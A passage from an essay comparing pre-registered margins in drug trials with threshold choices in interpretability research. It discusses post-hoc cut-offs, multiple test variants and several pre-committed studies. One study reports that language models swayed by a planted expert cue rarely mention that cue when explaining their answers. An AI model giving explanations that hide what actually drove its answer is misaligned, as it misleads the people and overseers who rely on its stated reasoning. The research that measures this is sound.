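The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages companies from setting or changing a margin after the results are in, because they can hardly prove that the data didn't influence the choice. It also describes a less obvious way to do this, in which a company fails to show that its drug is better and then presents the same data as evidence that the drug is not much worse (non-inferiority). The agency considers this rarely acceptable. No margin was fixed in advance, and the trial may have been run with too little care for the new purpose, since missed pills make superiority harder to show but non-inferiority easier. The agency's draft also rejects an "arbitrary achievable margin", chosen because a trial of feasible size can meet it.

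The same thing can happen in interpretability without anyone intending to mislead. A researcher hopes to find a circuit that fully reproduces a behaviour, finds one that reproduces 87% of it, and concludes that the circuit is faithful because it is above 85%. Reporting the 87% is fine, but if the researcher chose 85% after seeing the score, the circuit could not have failed. Few researchers report when they chose the threshold, so readers usually can't tell whether they chose it before or after seeing the score.

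Researchers can also keep the threshold and change the test. Miller and colleagues identified six choices that affect a circuit's score. If each had only two options, there would be 64 versions of the test. A bad circuit with a 5% chance of passing each version would have a 96% chance of passing at least one if the results were independent. The real figure would be lower because the results aren't independent. But a researcher can try all 64 versions in an afternoon, which a drug company can't do with clinical trials.

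A threshold that depends on the data can even guarantee a result. Sarkar and Deka compare two versions of Gemma 2, one with about 3.5 times as many parameters as the other, and define the top 2% of each model's features as "influential". They report that both models have exactly 328 influential features, but any model with 16,384 features would, because 2% of 16,384 is 328. They acknowledge this and base their claim on other comparisons, such as applying one model's cut-off to the other, which gave 336.

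### Early attempts to commit in advance

Several studies from 2026 fixed their criteria before seeing the results. Sarkar and Deka's paper is instructive because it failed some of its own tests. Its main claim is that widening an autoencoder adds influential features much more slowly than it adds features overall. Making the autoencoder 64 times wider multiplied the number of features that were ever active by 15.6, but the number of influential ones by only 4.35. Sarkar and Deka checked whether this depended on the cut-off for "influential" by making it looser and stricter. They had decided in advance that growth in influential features had to stay below a factor of 10 for at least four of the five cut-offs.

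| Cut-off, relative to the original | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in influential features | 21.4 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Only three passed, so Sarkar and Deka reported the verdict as "FAIL". They argue that the claim still holds because the loosest cut-offs can't separate real effects from noise. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. Their results also missed two other criteria they had set in advance. One required a correlation above 0.70 between how often a feature is active and whether it is influential, but they found 0.24.

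An appendix to the same paper describes another test of the cut-off, over a narrower range, in which growth stayed between 4.0 and 4.7. Sarkar and Deka conclude there that the finding is robust. The two tests conflict, because growth was 12.3 at 0.3 times the original cut-off in one and at most 4.7 at 0.25 times in the other. The abstract lists robustness to the threshold among the paper's controls without mentioning the failure. Without the commitment, Sarkar and Deka could have published only the favourable test, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

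Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a three-stage procedure. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and registers it before generating the test data. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism, with controls, and finally tests whether the claim holds under new conditions with all settings fixed. Bugaud applied this procedure to a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92% of the actual cases. The interventions broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts. The thresholds also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which is good evidence that they could rule out a wrong one.

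Training new networks after registering the prediction prevents the researcher from seeing the results first, but it works only for claims about many networks, and only if those networks take little compute to train. Someone studying one published language model can run the test privately, choose a margin that the circuit meets, and then register it. Testing on new prompts reduces this problem, especially if somebody else writes them.

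Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to prevent such searching within a single study. Eftekharizadeh tested whether a language model, when explaining its answer, uses the information that led to it. Each prompt included a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh built the methods on one part of the data, settled the remaining choices on a second, and analysed a third only once. The rules also prohibited continuing to strengthen an intervention until it produced an effect.

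In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the model's activations that tracked the expert's option, and changing the activations along it had a large effect. Random directions with matching geometry had a smaller effect, so an ordinary control would have supported the claim. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed. A fourth model later passed on one measure. Eftekharizadeh did not change the criterion and reported the pass along with two other possible explanations for it. Eftekharizadeh treats a failure as "not established" rather than as proof that the model ignores the information, much as a failed non-inferiority trial doesn't prove that a drug is worse.

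Committing to a criterion in advance ensured that Sarkar and Deka didn't choose the number to fit the answer, but it didn't make the criterion reasonable. It isn't obvious why growth below a factor of 10 at four cut-offs, rather than three, should have decided their question.

### Enforcement without a regulator

Regulators can reject a drug if its maker ignores the rules, but no body has that power over interpretability claims. The field also hasn't agreed on what such a body would enforce. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, points out that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, contains nothing unnecessary and holds beyond the cases studied.

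Conferences are the nearest substitute for a regulator. *Position* (2026) proposes adding requirements to the submission checklists of the main machine-learning conferences. Authors would have to state whether they are making a causal claim and list the assumptions behind it. For each core assumption, they would have to test it, show how the conclusions change if it is wrong, or state what finding would count against it. This would make vague claims harder to publish. But reviewers see a paper after the results are in, whereas a regulator can object to a margin before the trial starts. Medicine's experience also suggests that a checklist won't be enough, since many trials left out a justification that the guidelines already called for.

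Interpretability's main advantage over medicine is that its tests are cheap to repeat. The publicly funded trials in Totton and colleagues' review typically cost £1.77 million and lasted five years. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, repeated 102 of its measurements on a second collection of text. The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance and labelled the analyses they added later. One finding held only for the first collection, and they reported it as limited to that collection.

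Readers who distrust a researcher's margin can also run the test with a margin of their own, as long as they have the model, the circuit and the exact procedure. Edwards and colleagues had the crovalimab trial data but not the company's assumptions, so they could show that the verdict was fragile but couldn't reproduce the original analysis. Similarly, readers can't reproduce a circuit paper's test if the paper leaves out its ablation or baseline.
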